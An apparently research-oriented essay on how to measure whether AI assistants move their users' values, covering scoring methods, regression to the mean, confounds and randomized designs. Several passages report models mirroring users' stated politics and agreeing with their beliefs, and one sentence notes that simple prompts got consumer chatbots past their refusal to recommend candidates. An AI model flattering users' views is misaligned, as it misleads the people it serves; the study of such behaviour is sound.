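A judge can get a good total score without differential accuracy, the only part most people would call insight into an individual's particular views. One study found that group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of their group would agree with various statements. Cronbach pointed out that the leaders might just have used the right range of percentages more often. In another experiment he cites, judges estimated how many people would pass each question of an ability test, and the worst judges' estimates correlated with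 the actual numbers at 0.56. After the experimenters told them how hard a few of the questions were, the correlation rose to 0.73, as good as the best judges had managed without help. Cronbach warned that researchers who combine the parts of the score risk "giving psychological interpretation to mathematical artifacts".

A user's closeness to an assistant can be divided into similar components. A user who starts giving higher answers to every question moves closer to any assistant that scores high, and one who adopts the positions all assistants share moves closer to all of them. Only a match with an assistant's distinctive positions corresponds to differential accuracy.

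Personality researchers now divide a profile into a normative part, which is the sample's average on each variable, and a distinctive part, which is how an individual departs from those averages. Furr (2008), in *A Framework for Profile Similarity*, combined both in one scheme for comparing profiles, and *A More Complete Picture of Personality* warns that similarity scores are easy to misinterpret unless researchers separate the two. For values, the normative part is large. Most people put benevolence above power, as did the six models compared earlier, so almost any user will resemble almost any assistant.

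This also means that zero is the wrong benchmark for unrelated profiles. An older study of vocational interests found that mothers' and fathers' profiles correlated at only 0.11 on average, not significantly different from zero. Etzel, Lüdtke and colleagues (2018), in *Similarity of vocational interest profiles within families*, point out that women's and men's typical interests differ so much that the profiles of a randomly paired man and woman should correlate negatively, so 0.11 could indicate real similarity. They compared the actual parents of 1,624 tenth graders with arbitrarily paired mothers and fathers and found that the real couples were more alike.

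In research on emotions, the normative part has the opposite effect. *A Comparison of Measures for Assessing Profile Similarity in Dyads* (Carlier, Karch and colleagues, 2024) found that raw correlations between partners' emotions were high for all couples at all times, because most people report more positive feelings than negative ones. It recommends subtracting item averages and avoiding the usual Pearson correlation. A correlation also ignores how far people moved, which is a further drawback for the directional test. If a user of A moved by +0.1, −0.1, 0 and −0.1 beyond the average, those movements would correlate perfectly with A's distinctive stances, and so would those of a user who moved ten times as far. The slope would be 0.01 for the first user and 0.10 for the second.

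Some studies also subtract each person's own average answer, to remove differences in how people use the scale. This corrects for elevation but can make values appear to move when they have barely changed. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants' adjusted scores suggested that they cared less about other people's welfare after talking with a chatbot. Their raw answers on those values had barely changed, but their average across all values had risen, so subtracting it lowered the adjusted scores. Reporting results with and without this adjustment is safer.

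If a single survey shows that users of assistant A distinctively resemble A, they may not have moved toward it, because they may have chosen an assistant that already resembled them. Miculka and Imhoff reached a similar conclusion about romantic partners. They found that partners were alike in political orientation (a correlation of 0.49) and in their tendency to believe in conspiracies (0.51), and somewhat alike in values (0.22 and 0.26 on two dimensions). Partners did not become more alike between survey rounds in either of the two samples, so Miculka and Imhoff concluded that people had chosen partners who already resembled them. However, the first sample's rounds were only two months apart, which is a short time in which to detect convergence.

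### Why distance from the assistant misleads

Research on social influence often relates how far people move to how far they started from the source. *Learning Social Influence with Unobserved Attention* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which a participant gives an opinion, sees another person's opinion or a persuasive article, and answers again. Researchers then plot the change against the initial distance. *Is there negative social influence?* (2014) reports that the more people disagreed with a source at first, the further they shifted toward it. The same analysis could be applied to assistants by checking whether the users who started furthest from their assistant's positions moved the most.

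Error in people's answers can make them seem to move toward or away from their assistant when their views haven't changed. For example, someone might usually answer 50 and use an assistant whose stance is 70. If they happen to answer 40 in the first round, they will probably answer closer to 50 in the second, so they will seem to have started far from the assistant's stance and moved toward it. If they happen to answer 60 first, they will seem to have started close and moved away. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

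The size of the effect is easy to work out. Let y be a user's true view, which stays the same, and let e_1 and e_2 be the errors in the two rounds. The change is e_2 − e_1, and the distance from the assistant's stance s is s − y − e_1. Both contain e_1 with a minus sign, so they tend to rise together. Among users of one assistant on one item, the slope of change on distance is

V_e / (V_y + V_e) = 1 − r

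where V_y and V_e are the variances of true views and errors, and r is the reliability of a single answer. When Rahman and colleagues tested their shortened value questionnaires on 100 people, the average reliability was 0.76. At that level, users would appear to close 24% of the gap without any influence, which is about what the opening case assumed for a real pull. And because s does not appear in the formula, they would appear to close 24% of the gap to any assistant, or to a number picked out of a hat.

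Medical researchers are familiar with this problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes many trials of blood pressure drugs that found the largest drops in patients with the highest initial readings. Researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for these patients, but the pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses. Part of the problem exists even without measurement error, because the change is calculated from the first measurement. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level* demonstrates this with random data for 50 imaginary subjects.

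*Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule* gives a formula for the correlation between the first answer and the change. When both rounds have the same spread, it is −√((1 − c)/2), where c is the correlation between the two rounds. The result is −0.71 if the answers in the two rounds are unrelated random numbers, and still −0.35 if they correlate at 0.76.

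Studies of stroke patients relate recovery to how far a patient's first score falls below the maximum. *Proportional Recovery After Stroke* shows that the slope of this relationship and the slope of the final score on the first score always add up to 1. The same holds when an assistant's stance replaces the maximum score. Finding that users closed 24% of the gap is therefore equivalent to finding that their second answers rose by 0.76 points for each point on the first.

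A comparison group can make the distance method usable. *Quantifying the effects of social influence* (2013) related changes in people's estimates to their distance from the group's average. It found a strong relationship among people who had seen the average and no particular relationship among those who had been told nothing about others' estimates. Error alone should have produced some relationship in the second group too, so the people in it must have repeated their guesses fairly consistently. Answers given a year apart are unlikely to be as stable.

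The directional test avoids the problem more simply. The researcher measures each assistant's distinctive stances from the assistant itself, so those stances contain none of the error in users' answers. But the problem returns if users already lean toward their assistant and the researcher adjusts for their first answers, as many would by habit.

On item 1, A's distinctive stance is +10 and B's is −10. Suppose that A's users average 57.5 and B's 52.5, that nobody's true view changes, and that reliability within each group is 0.8. If users answer 60 in the first round, their second answers will tend to fall a fifth of the way back to their own group's average, so A's users will average 59.5 and B's 58.5. Dividing this one-point difference by the 20 points between the two distinctive stances gives a slope of 0.05, half the match in the worked example, even though nobody's true view changed.

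*Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* found the same thing in simulations. A predictor related to people's true starting level could appear to affect their change even when nothing had changed, and more reliable measurement did not necessarily remove this false effect. It disappeared when the researchers let starting level and change correlate instead of using starting level to predict change.

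Leaving out the first answer can make γ too small, because users who already lean toward their assistant have less distance to move. In the case just described, γ would understate the assistant's pull by a quarter. This is the safer error because it cannot create a match where there is no pull. When researchers assign people to assistants at random, the groups start out alike on average, so adjusting for the first answer does little harm. Rahman and colleagues assigned people at random and found the same shift with and without the adjustment.

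### Scoring users against assistants they do not use

Researchers can catch many of these mistakes with a placebo check, scoring A's users against B, C and D as if they had used those assistants. Raw closeness fails this check in the worked example, where B's users got 4 points closer to both assistants. Regressing change on distance also fails, because users appear to close the same share of the gap to every assistant.

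Distinctive stances add up to zero across the assistants on each item, so a group that scores above zero against its own assistant must score below zero, on average, against the others. With two assistants, if A's users score 0.10 against A, their placebo score is −0.10. With four assistants that differ equally from one another, a pull of 0.10 toward A would give about −0.03 against each of the others. The average placebo score therefore adds no evidence beyond the group's own score. It is more useful to check whether each group scores highest against its own assistant.

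The score may not clearly show which assistant users moved toward if two assistants are alike. When Etzel and colleagues compared parents with their children, the pairs were more alike than arbitrary pairs, regardless of sex. After the researchers accounted for the parents' similarity to each other, only mothers and daughters, and fathers and sons, were still more alike than arbitrary pairs. A daughter might resemble her father partly because he resembles her mother. Similarly, users of assistant A may seem to move toward assistant C because C resembles A. Entering both assistants' distinctive stances into one regression helps if the two assistants differ on enough items.

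A better placebo is an assistant that nobody in the study uses, perhaps one available only in another country. The researcher measures its distance from the same average but leaves it out of that average, so its score can be zero. The score should be zero unless the placebo resembles an assistant that people in the study do use.

The same idea works for single conversations. Rahman and colleagues compared the advice participants wrote with what their own chatbot had told them, and with another participant's conversation with the same chatbot about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the participant's own conversation. Because the topic was the same, this difference is better evidence of uptake than raw overlap. But both conversations used the same model, so the comparison cannot show whether one assistant's influence differs from another's.

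### What a handful of assistants can show

A study may have thousands of users, but they come in only a few groups, and users of one assistant can share much besides the assistant. Their employers may have chosen it for them, or it may be popular in a country that has just held an election. Suppose individual changes on an item have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each group also shares a random shift with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 2,500 users of A, individual differences contribute a standard error of only 0.2 points to the group's average change. Adding users does not reduce the error from the shared shift, so the true standard error is about 1.02 points, five times what a researcher would report by treating the users as independent.

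A cautious approach treats each user group as a single unit. The researcher leaves every group's movement unchanged, assigns the assistants' stance profiles to the groups in every possible order, and calculates the match each time. The p-value is the share of these assignments that produce a match at least as large as the real assignment does.

| Assistants | Possible labelings | Smallest possible p |
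|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.008 |

A study of three assistants can't reach the usual threshold of 0.05 on this test, however many users it has. With four, the correct labeling has to score higher than all 23 others, and if it comes second, p is 0.08. Adding a fifth assistant therefore helps this test far more than adding users, provided that the fifth has enough users for their movement to be measured.

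Adding more items doesn't solve the problem either. A researcher could shuffle the distinctive stances across items instead of across groups, and forty items can be ordered in a vast number of ways, but this treats the items as independent. If A's users became more traditional for some unrelated reason, their answers to all ten questions about tradition would shift together, and the researcher would count one change ten times.

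Random assignment justifies shuffling the assistants' names among individual people. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 150 people to three chatbots and compared the directions in which each group's values moved, expressed as angles on Schwartz's circle of values. The three directions lay within 10.4 degrees of each other. When the researchers shuffled the chatbots' names among participants, the spread was that small or smaller in 22% of shuffles, so there was no sign that the chatbots had moved people's values in different directions.

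Even a clear difference between randomly assigned groups would leave some doubt about its cause. Claude's first replies in that experiment had a median length of 191 words, and Gemini's 87. The researchers found no link between how many words people received and how far their values moved, but assistants also differ in tone, warmth and much else. With three assistants, one of these traits could easily correlate with their stances by chance.

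### Mixed use, scale limits and choices made in advance

The model can handle people who use more than one assistant if the researcher records each dose separately. Let T_ik be user i's dose of assistant k. The term T_i·d_k(i)j then becomes

Σ_k T_ik·d_kj

which adds up each assistant's distinctive stance multiplied by the time spent with it. The δ term uses the same stances, averaged according to each assistant's share of the person's use. On item 1 of the worked example, someone who spends 90 minutes a day with A and 30 with B gets 1.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 10. A researcher who recorded only the main assistant would have entered 2 × 10 = 20, and would have found half the true pull among such users.

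People who divide their time equally between A and B score zero and should show only common drift, so they are a useful comparison group. But time spent can be a misleading measure if someone takes programming questions to one assistant and family problems to the other. For items about family, the second assistant should count for more than its share of the time.

Users who start near an end of the scale have little room to move further, which can hide a match or even reverse it. Suppose A's users start at 95 on item 1 and B's at 80, and something in the news would raise everyone by 8 points. A's users can rise only 5 before they reach 100, while B's rise the full 8. After the researcher subtracts the average rise of 6.5, A's users stand at −1.5 on an item where A's distinctive stance is +10. The slope is −0.15, so users seem to have moved away from their own assistant, by more than they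 moved toward it in the worked example. People who chose an assistant that shares their view are the most likely to start near the end of the scale. The best protection is to use items on which few people start near either end. If the researcher drops an item for this reason, they should do so after the first round, before anyone has seen how users moved.

The same applies to every other choice of items. Suppose no assistant has any influence, and the estimated match for a single item varies around zero with a standard deviation of 0.10. A researcher who keeps the half of the items with the higher estimates, perhaps because the others seem poorly worded in hindsight, will find an average match of about 0.08, close to the 0.10 in the worked example.

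Choosing a score after seeing the results does similar damage. Carlier and colleagues began with 88 measures of profile similarity and kept 43 that were usable and distinct. A researcher who tried several and reported the most striking result would probably find an apparent effect. Preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting data, removes most of this freedom. For the directional test, the plan should list the items, the assistants that make up the average, the measure of dose and the formula for the score. If a pattern appears only in items or measures outside the plan, the researcher needs a new group of users to test it.

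## How a match can arise without influence, and influence without a match

Even when the calculation is right, users may have moved toward their assistant's positions for reasons unrelated to the assistant. An assistant can also influence its users without moving them toward its distinctive positions. A researcher with the right records can test for most of these possibilities. How likely each one is depends partly on who uses which assistant.

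### Who uses which assistant

In the United States, chatbot users as a whole are politically balanced. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February for *Americans and AI 2026* and found that 49% of Republicans and 50% of Democrats use a chatbot, counting people who lean toward each party. Use differs much more by age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those aged 65 and over.

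Individual products attract somewhat different people. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* and *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* both draw on the same survey and give the share of each group that ever uses each chatbot. Ipsos (2026) asked another 2,021 adults in March which services they had used in the past week.

| Assistant | All adults (%) | Ages 18–29 (%) | Ages 65+ (%) | Men (%) | Women (%) | Used in past week (%) |
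|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44 | 61 | 19 | 44 | 44 | 31 |
| Gemini | 24 | 30 | 11 | 29 | 20 | 21 |
| Copilot | 17 | 17 | 10 | 22 | 13 | 11 |
| Grok | 8 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude | 6 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 3 |

The evidence on use by party is weaker. *From "I've Heard of That" to "I Use It"*, an undated report by the market research firm EMI Research Solutions, found recent ChatGPT use among 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. Both figures exceed the 44% of all adults who told Pew that they ever use ChatGPT, so the firm's sample probably contains unusually keen users. Its companion report, *Who Knows Generative AI?*, covers familiarity rather than use. It found that 19% of each party knew Claude, while 18% of Republicans and 15% of Democrats knew Grok.

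People who work in politics seem to be much more divided. *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, from the newsletter anchorchange, reports a survey of campaign professionals in which Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and Grok's users were almost all Republicans. A study that recruited politically active people could therefore face much stronger selection than one that recruited the general public. All these figures are American, so a study in several countries would need figures for each one.

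### Users who already agreed, or were already moving

People may pick an assistant that already agrees with them. This alone doesn't produce a match, because the test measures change in users' views. If A's users start at 60 and B's at 40 and both groups stay there, neither has moved toward its assistant. Selection becomes a problem when an assistant's users come from a group whose views are shifting anyway.

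If the population has equal numbers of men and women, the survey figures imply that about 73% of Grok's users are men, compared with half of ChatGPT's. Suppose that men's answers on some item rise by 3 points in a year, for reasons unrelated to AI, while women's stay the same. The average answer will then rise by 2.2 points among Grok's users and 1.5 points among ChatGPT's. If Grok's stance on that item is 10 points above ChatGPT's, the 0.7-point difference between the two groups of users gives a slope of 0.07, not far below the 0.10 in the worked example.

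Most of this false match would appear in δ, the part of the match that doesn't depend on dose, because Grok's light users are probably mostly men too. It would affect γ only if the share of men rose more steeply with dose among Grok's users than among ChatGPT's. Researchers can check by comparing users of the two assistants who have the same age, sex, party and occupation.

Occupation belongs on that list because it affects how much people use AI. Bloom and Makridis (2026), in *The Politics of AI*, found that 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at work at least weekly in late 2025. The gap disappeared once they accounted for education, industry and occupation. So a researcher who ignored people's jobs might mistake a trend among office workers for an effect of their heavy use of AI.

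People who choose an assistant to suit views that are already changing are harder to account for. Someone who is becoming more conservative might switch from ChatGPT to Grok and continue in the same direction. Suppose she answers the same question every six months, her answers are 50, 54, 58 and 62, and she switches at the third survey. A study that began when she switched would record a 4-point move toward Grok's position. The two earlier surveys would show that she had already been moving at the same rate for a year.

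This suggests testing whether the assistant people later choose predicts how their values were changing beforehand. If future Grok users were already moving toward Grok's positions, Grok didn't cause that part of the movement. The test requires at least two surveys before people start using the assistant. It also misses sudden events. A religious conversion could change someone's views and her choice of assistant in the same month, leaving no earlier trend to find. To rule that out, researchers need the designs covered in the next section, in which people don't choose their assistant.

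People also adjust their dose over time. If users who drift away from A's positions become annoyed with A and cut back, the remaining heavy users will be those who drifted toward it. The match will then increase with dose, which is the pattern γ measures. A partial remedy is to record dose in the first weeks and relate it only to later changes in values.

### Sources that reach both the assistant and its users

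An assistant and its users may get their views from the same source. For Grok, a likely source is the social network X. Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, point out that people on X regularly ask Grok to check claims and settle disputes, so those users also read X. If opinion on X shifts, both Grok and its users may shift with it.

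One test suggests that Grok's sources matter a great deal to its election recommendations. International Business Times UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study by Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. The researchers used the API and required Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. Grok cited X in 41% of its answers and a Christian conservative voter guide in 39%.

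Parikh then switched off web search for 30 of the races. According to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*, Grok made no choice in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, while GPT still picked the Democrat in 24. Grok's Republican lean seems to have come largely from what it found online. But thirty races is a small sample, and every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (fragments of text) that the researchers could neither see nor remove.

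A Grok user who reads the same voter guide that Grok draws on could arrive at Grok's position without Grok's influence. Reading X could produce the same kind of match. To test this, a researcher can compare people who read X but don't use Grok with people who use Grok but don't read X. If X alone is responsible, the first group will move toward Grok's position and the second won't. If the second group moves too, X can't be the whole explanation. The record of what people read should date from before they started using Grok, because Grok may send people to X, and adjusting for reading that Grok caused would remove part of its influence from the estimate.

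### Stances that follow the users

Users can also influence the assistant. Developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and Timoneda summarizes research showing that models trained this way learn to agree with users' stated beliefs. If a company trained new versions of its assistant on feedback from its own users, the assistant's stance could move toward those users' views.

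Suppose A, B and all their users start at 50 on an item. A news event then moves A's users to 60, and A's next version also moves to 60. A researcher who measures the assistants only at the end will find that A's stance is higher than B's and that A's users have moved toward it. The assistants' starting stances would have predicted no difference between the two groups of users. The order of events is therefore informative, because if the assistant led, its stance should change first.

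The same error can happen within one person's conversations if researchers measure the assistant's stance from participants' own chat logs. If the assistant adjusts its answers to each participant, the logs will show it agreeing with them even if they never changed their minds. The main measurement of stance should therefore come from new accounts with no stored information about the user. The logs, which contain what participants read, are better for finding out which topics they discussed.

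### Answers that the assistant wrote

Some participants may ask their assistant to write their survey answers. Those answers could then match the assistant's positions even if the participants' own views haven't changed. *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily people accept such text. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political proposals, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from one of those three inputs, and the participant could edit it.

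Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own 63% of the time. Just over half of those who preferred it did so because it reflected their opinion better. Yet readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI judged the writers 4.5 points more extreme, on a scale from 0 to 100, when AI had helped. In a follow-up study, Röttger and colleagues warned some writers that AI might distort how others saw them, but the warning did not reliably change how often they edited the text.

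All three models made writers seem more extreme, and this shared effect on AI-written answers can produce a directional match, not just common drift, if users already lean toward their assistant. Suppose that on one item 70% of A's users are on A's side of the midpoint and 30% are on the other, and that the split is reversed for B's users. Everyone writes their own answer in the first survey and uses AI in the second, which pushes each coded answer 4 points further from the midpoint. On average, A's users then move 1.6 points toward A, and B's users move 1.6 points toward B. With distinctive stances of +10 and −10, the slope is 0.16, although nobody's opinion has changed. Heavy users are probably more likely to write with AI, so the false match would also increase with dose.

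Essays and other open-text answers are most vulnerable to being written with the assistant's help. A researcher can use rating scales for the main score, record whether people paste their answers, and interview a random subset by phone or in person. If the match appears in the online answers but not in the interviews, the assistant may have changed what people submit without changing what they think.

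### Shared stances and topics that never come up

Assistants may influence users' values even when a study finds no match. If every assistant influenced its users equally and in the same direction, the study would show only a drift common to all users. A researcher would have to compare users with non-users to learn whether AI caused that drift.

In the United States, a study can still compare users with non-users, since about half of adults never use a chatbot. Roughly seven in ten of these non-users told Gottfried and colleagues that they were unlikely to start within a year, so many would remain non-users throughout a study. But the two groups differ in age and interest: 77% of people aged 65 and over are non-users, compared with 34% of those under 30, and six in ten non-users say lack of interest is a major reason they don't use chatbots. Matching on age would help with the age difference,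 but the difference in interest is harder to remove.

A pull can also go undetected because users never raise the topic. Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports that 8% of adults, or about one in six chatbot users, were using chatbots for election information in October. Of those adults, 40% wanted suggestions about how to vote, which is about 3% of all adults. In the Convovo study, the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok initially declined to recommend a candidate, though simple prompts could get around this. So very few people may encounter the large difference that Convovo found through the API.

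Suppose an assistant moves people 10% of the way toward its stance on an election issue, but only the one in six who ask about elections. The average user will move less than 2% of the way. Even a heavy user will have almost no exposure to the assistant's politics if they spend those hours on spreadsheets and recipes. To account for this, researchers can record which subjects each person discusses, then measure the person's match with the assistant separately on those subjects and on the rest. If the assistant is responsible, the match should be stronger on the subjects they discussed. This comparison isn't conclusive, because people tend to discuss what they already have on their minds.

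### Mirroring

When an assistant mirrors its users, two people with the same product may hear different positions. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, measured this in ten models, on ten contested topics, in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They started with questions from national election surveys and gave the models hints about the user's politics in several ways:

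- They swapped politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", without changing what the question asked.
- They built an assumption into the question, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow.
- They kept the question the same and put a short biography of the user before it, drawn from 2,700 invented profiles.

Loaded terms from opposite sides moved the answers an average of 0.74 points apart on a five-point scale, and opposing assumptions moved them 1.14 points apart. The second figure is harder to interpret because a model may accept an assumption without changing its position on the policy. Swapping terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of comparisons for the seven open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) and in 4.2% for the three closed ones. GPT-6 Luna accounted for most of the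 closed models' reversals. With multiple-choice answers, it switched sides in 20.9% of cases, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

In the biographies, only a stated ideology made much difference; race, gender, age and education had little effect. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open-weight models. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left Gemini and one open-weight model out of this part. For comparison, the gap between Claude and Gemini in the advice study by Jeripity Venkata was 0.43 points on a five-point scale. The topics and model versions differ, but a user's stated politics can apparently change the answers they get more than their choice of assistant does.

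Each of these tests was a single exchange with an invented user, but real assistants may also remember people between conversations. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) examined this in ChatGPT. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu gave it the views of an invented Republican and an invented Democrat on abortion, gun rights, vaccination and diversity programs, without naming a party. They either wrote the views into the custom instructions (a text box where users describe themselves) or, on separate accounts, got ChatGPT to store them in its memory through conversation. They then asked eight questions on other subjects in new chats. ChatGPT's answers mentioned the economy and local matters more for the Republican, and democracy and global matters more for the Democrat.

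This was a qualitative study of one model, GPT-4o, with three invented users, so chance may explain some of the differences. Timoneda found less carry-over from one topic to another. After users had revealed their views on abortion, only Grok's answers about gun control followed those views, not GPT-5.5's. That test took place within one conversation, without memory. If memory makes answers more personal, the heaviest users will get the most personal ones, so the match might weaken rather than grow as use increases.

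Mirroring need not hide a match if two assistants still differ when they talk to the same kind of user. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, on a scale where 10 means legal in all cases, GPT-5.5 averaged 8.40 with the most liberal users and 4.82 with the most conservative. Grok 4.3 averaged 4.05 and 0.07. Both mirrored their users, but Grok stayed more than 4 points below GPT-5.5 with both groups. Grok's averages come from few answers because it refused 85% of the time.

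Pineapple on pizza shows the opposite. GPT-5.5 was more favorable than Claude when neither knew the user's taste, but less favorable with users who had said they disliked it, averaging 3.4 to Claude's 4.5. A researcher who had measured both assistants on new accounts would have expected GPT-5.5's users to move toward pineapple relative to Claude's. Among users who disliked it, the assistants' influence would have been in the other direction.

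The solution is to measure the stance that each assistant expresses to people with different starting views. If s_kj(y) is assistant k's stance on item j when it talks to someone whose view is y, and m_j(y) is the average across assistants for that kind of person, the distinctive stance becomes

d_kj(y) = s_kj(y) − m_j(y)

The researcher would then score each participant against what their assistant tells people like them. Sorting participants by party or by an earlier survey is safer than sorting them by their first answer in the study, because any chance error in that answer also affects the measured change.

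Refusals can also depend on the user. Claude took a position in 35% of its abortion answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3% of its abortion answers to everyone else. Any influence from its direct answers on abortion would therefore fall mostly on a small share of its users and would barely show in an average over all of them.

Some models also accommodate one political side more than the other. Elbouanani and colleagues ran about 150,000 debates between four open-weight models and simulated users. In some debates, users with different politics defended the same conservative position with arguments typical of their own side. By the fifth turn, the models accepted 37.0% of the left-leaning users' arguments and 10.8% of the radical right users'. This pattern depends on training. After the researchers trained one model further on political articles from Wikipedia, it was 13.1 percentage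 points more likely to accept arguments from the left than from the right. Training on articles from Grokipedia, xAI's online encyclopedia, reduced the difference to 1.2 points in favor of the right.

If a commercial assistant behaved like most of these models, it would mostly agree with its left-leaning users and argue with its right-leaning ones. A match might then appear only among the right-leaning users, so it makes sense to score the two groups separately. If an assistant mirrors its users, reinforcing whatever they already think, their answers should move apart while the average barely changes. Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions spread further apart after people discussed policies with an AI, though they didn't establish that mirroring was the reason.

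### Several assistants and new versions

Many people use more than one assistant. Pew asked about seven chatbots, and the shares of adults who use each one add up to 116%, while only 49% use any chatbot. The average user has therefore tried about 2.4 of them. At least 19% of adults, or about four in ten chatbot users, must use more than one, even if the overlap is concentrated in as few people as possible.

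Pew asked about any use, so some of these people may have tried a second assistant and dropped it. But the weekly figures from Ipsos, added across services, come to at least 83% of adults. Roughly half of adults use chatbots, so even if all of them had used one that week, they would have averaged about 1.7 services each.

A person who splits their time between assistants with opposite stances may be strongly influenced by both and end up where they started. Hours of use can also mislead if people take different subjects to different assistants. PYMNTS's *Employees Say Claude Is the AI They Can't Work Without* reports that people increasingly use different tools for different parts of life, preferring ChatGPT for personal tasks and valuing Claude at work.

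It is better to include everyone than to study only people who use a single assistant, because those people may be unusual and smaller products have few of them. A national sample of 2,000 adults would include about 60 weekly Claude users, many of whom probably use ChatGPT too. The study can record use of each assistant separately and check whether the match is strongest among people who use only one.

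An assistant's influence can be hidden if a new version moves users back the other way. In February 2026, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 on abortion when it took a position with strongly liberal users. When Timoneda repeated the conversations with Grok 4.3 in July, the averages for these users were between 3.9 and 4.7. A liberal who used Grok all year could have become more certain of her view in the spring and less certain in the summer. If a researcher surveyed her only in January and December, the two changes could cancel out. Surveys shortly before and after a major release would separate them. If users changed direction when the assistant did, these surveys would also provide stronger evidence of influence, since little else would explain a reversal at that moment.

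### Users who move away from a stance

Some people may react against an assistant whose views they dislike. In Timoneda's study, Grok increasingly argued for restrictions as strongly liberal users described their support for legal abortion, and its last replies averaged 3.49. A real user might be persuaded by these arguments, ignore them, or oppose restrictions more firmly.

If 60% of an assistant's users move 1 point toward its stance and 40% move 1.5 points away, the average change is zero. The assistant has influenced everyone, but the test shows no match. To detect this, a researcher can group users by how far their views were from the assistant's at the start, preferably using an earlier survey, and score each group separately. Users who started close should move closer and those who started far away should move further away, with larger shifts at higher exposure to the assistant.

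Measurement error can't easily explain why the most distant users moved away from the assistant's position, because it makes people who start far from a position seem to approach it. Mirroring can explain it, because an assistant that agrees with distant users would encourage them to move further from its usual stance. Conversation logs can help distinguish mirroring from a reaction against the assistant, since users can only react against a stance that the assistant expressed. Such reactions may not be common, since the experiments in *Is there negative social influence?* found the opposite pattern.

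### Patterns and checks

| Rival explanation | Expected pattern | Check |
|---|---|---|
| People choose an assistant that already agrees with them | Groups differ at the start but don't move apart | Score change instead of closeness |
| An assistant's users belong to a group whose views are shifting | False match, mostly at every dose; similar people who don't use the assistant move too | Compare people of the same age, sex, party and occupation |
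| People already moving choose an assistant that fits | False match that began before first use | Survey people at least twice before they start |
| Users who drift away cut back | False match that grows with dose; views change before use falls | Use the dose from the first weeks |
| The assistant and its users share a source | False match; readers of the source move without the assistant | Record media use before first use, and compare readers with non-readers |
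| The assistant's stance follows its users | False match; users move first and the assistant later | Measure stances at the start, on new accounts |
| The assistant writes the survey answers | False match in written answers that is weaker in interviews | Use rating scales and interview a random subset |
| All assistants share the stance | No match; heavy users of every assistant move together | Compare users with similar non-users |
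| Users never raise the topic | Weak match overall, stronger on topics they discuss | Record topics and score them separately |
| The assistant mirrors its users | Weak or no match; opinions spread apart while the average barely moves | Measure the stance each assistant expresses to different kinds of user |
| People use several assistants | Weak match overall, stronger among people who use only one | Record the dose of each assistant |
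| The version changes during the study | Weak or no match over the whole period; users change direction after the release | Measure stances and survey users around each release |
| Some users react against the stance | Weak or no match; distant users move further away, more so at higher doses | Score by starting distance and read conversation logs |

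## Studies in which people do not choose their assistant

Many of the rival explanations above depend on people choosing their own assistant. Someone who is already becoming more conservative can't switch to Grok to suit her new views if a lottery or her employer decides which assistant she uses. Researchers who study news media have dealt with the same problem in three ways that could also work for AI assistants. They have assigned people to a newspaper or channel at random, studied people whose viewing changed because of someone else's decision, and followed readers whose newspaper changed its politics.

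### Assigning assistants at random

In a randomised trial, a researcher recruits people who are willing to use any of several assistants, surveys their values, and randomly assigns each person one of the assistants. After some weeks or months, everyone answers the same questions again, and the researcher measures how far each group moved toward or away from each assistant's distinctive positions. Because assignment is random, people whose views were already changing should be about equally common in each group.

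The comparison has to include everyone assigned to each assistant, even people who barely used it. Dropping them would bring back self-selection, because people who dislike an assistant's positions may be the ones who stop using it. But including them weakens the contrast between the groups, as does any time people spend with an assistant they were not assigned.

The lottery also no longer ensures that the groups are comparable if one group loses more people, or different kinds of people, before the last survey. The researcher can check whether the groups had similar values at the start, whether the same is true of the people who stayed, and which assistants people used. Assistants differ in tone as well as stance, so it also matters whether the groups' answers diverged only on the items where the assistants' stances differ.

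Gerber, Karlan and Bergan (2009), in *Does the Media Matter?*, ran an experiment of this kind with two Washington-area newspapers, the conservative *Washington Times* and the more liberal *Washington Post*. Shortly before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, they surveyed 3,347 households in one county that said they took neither paper. They gave 965 of them a free ten-week subscription to the *Post* and 950 a subscription to the *Times*, and left 1,432 as a control group. A week after the election they interviewed 1,081 people again, without mentioning any link between the survey and the free newspaper.

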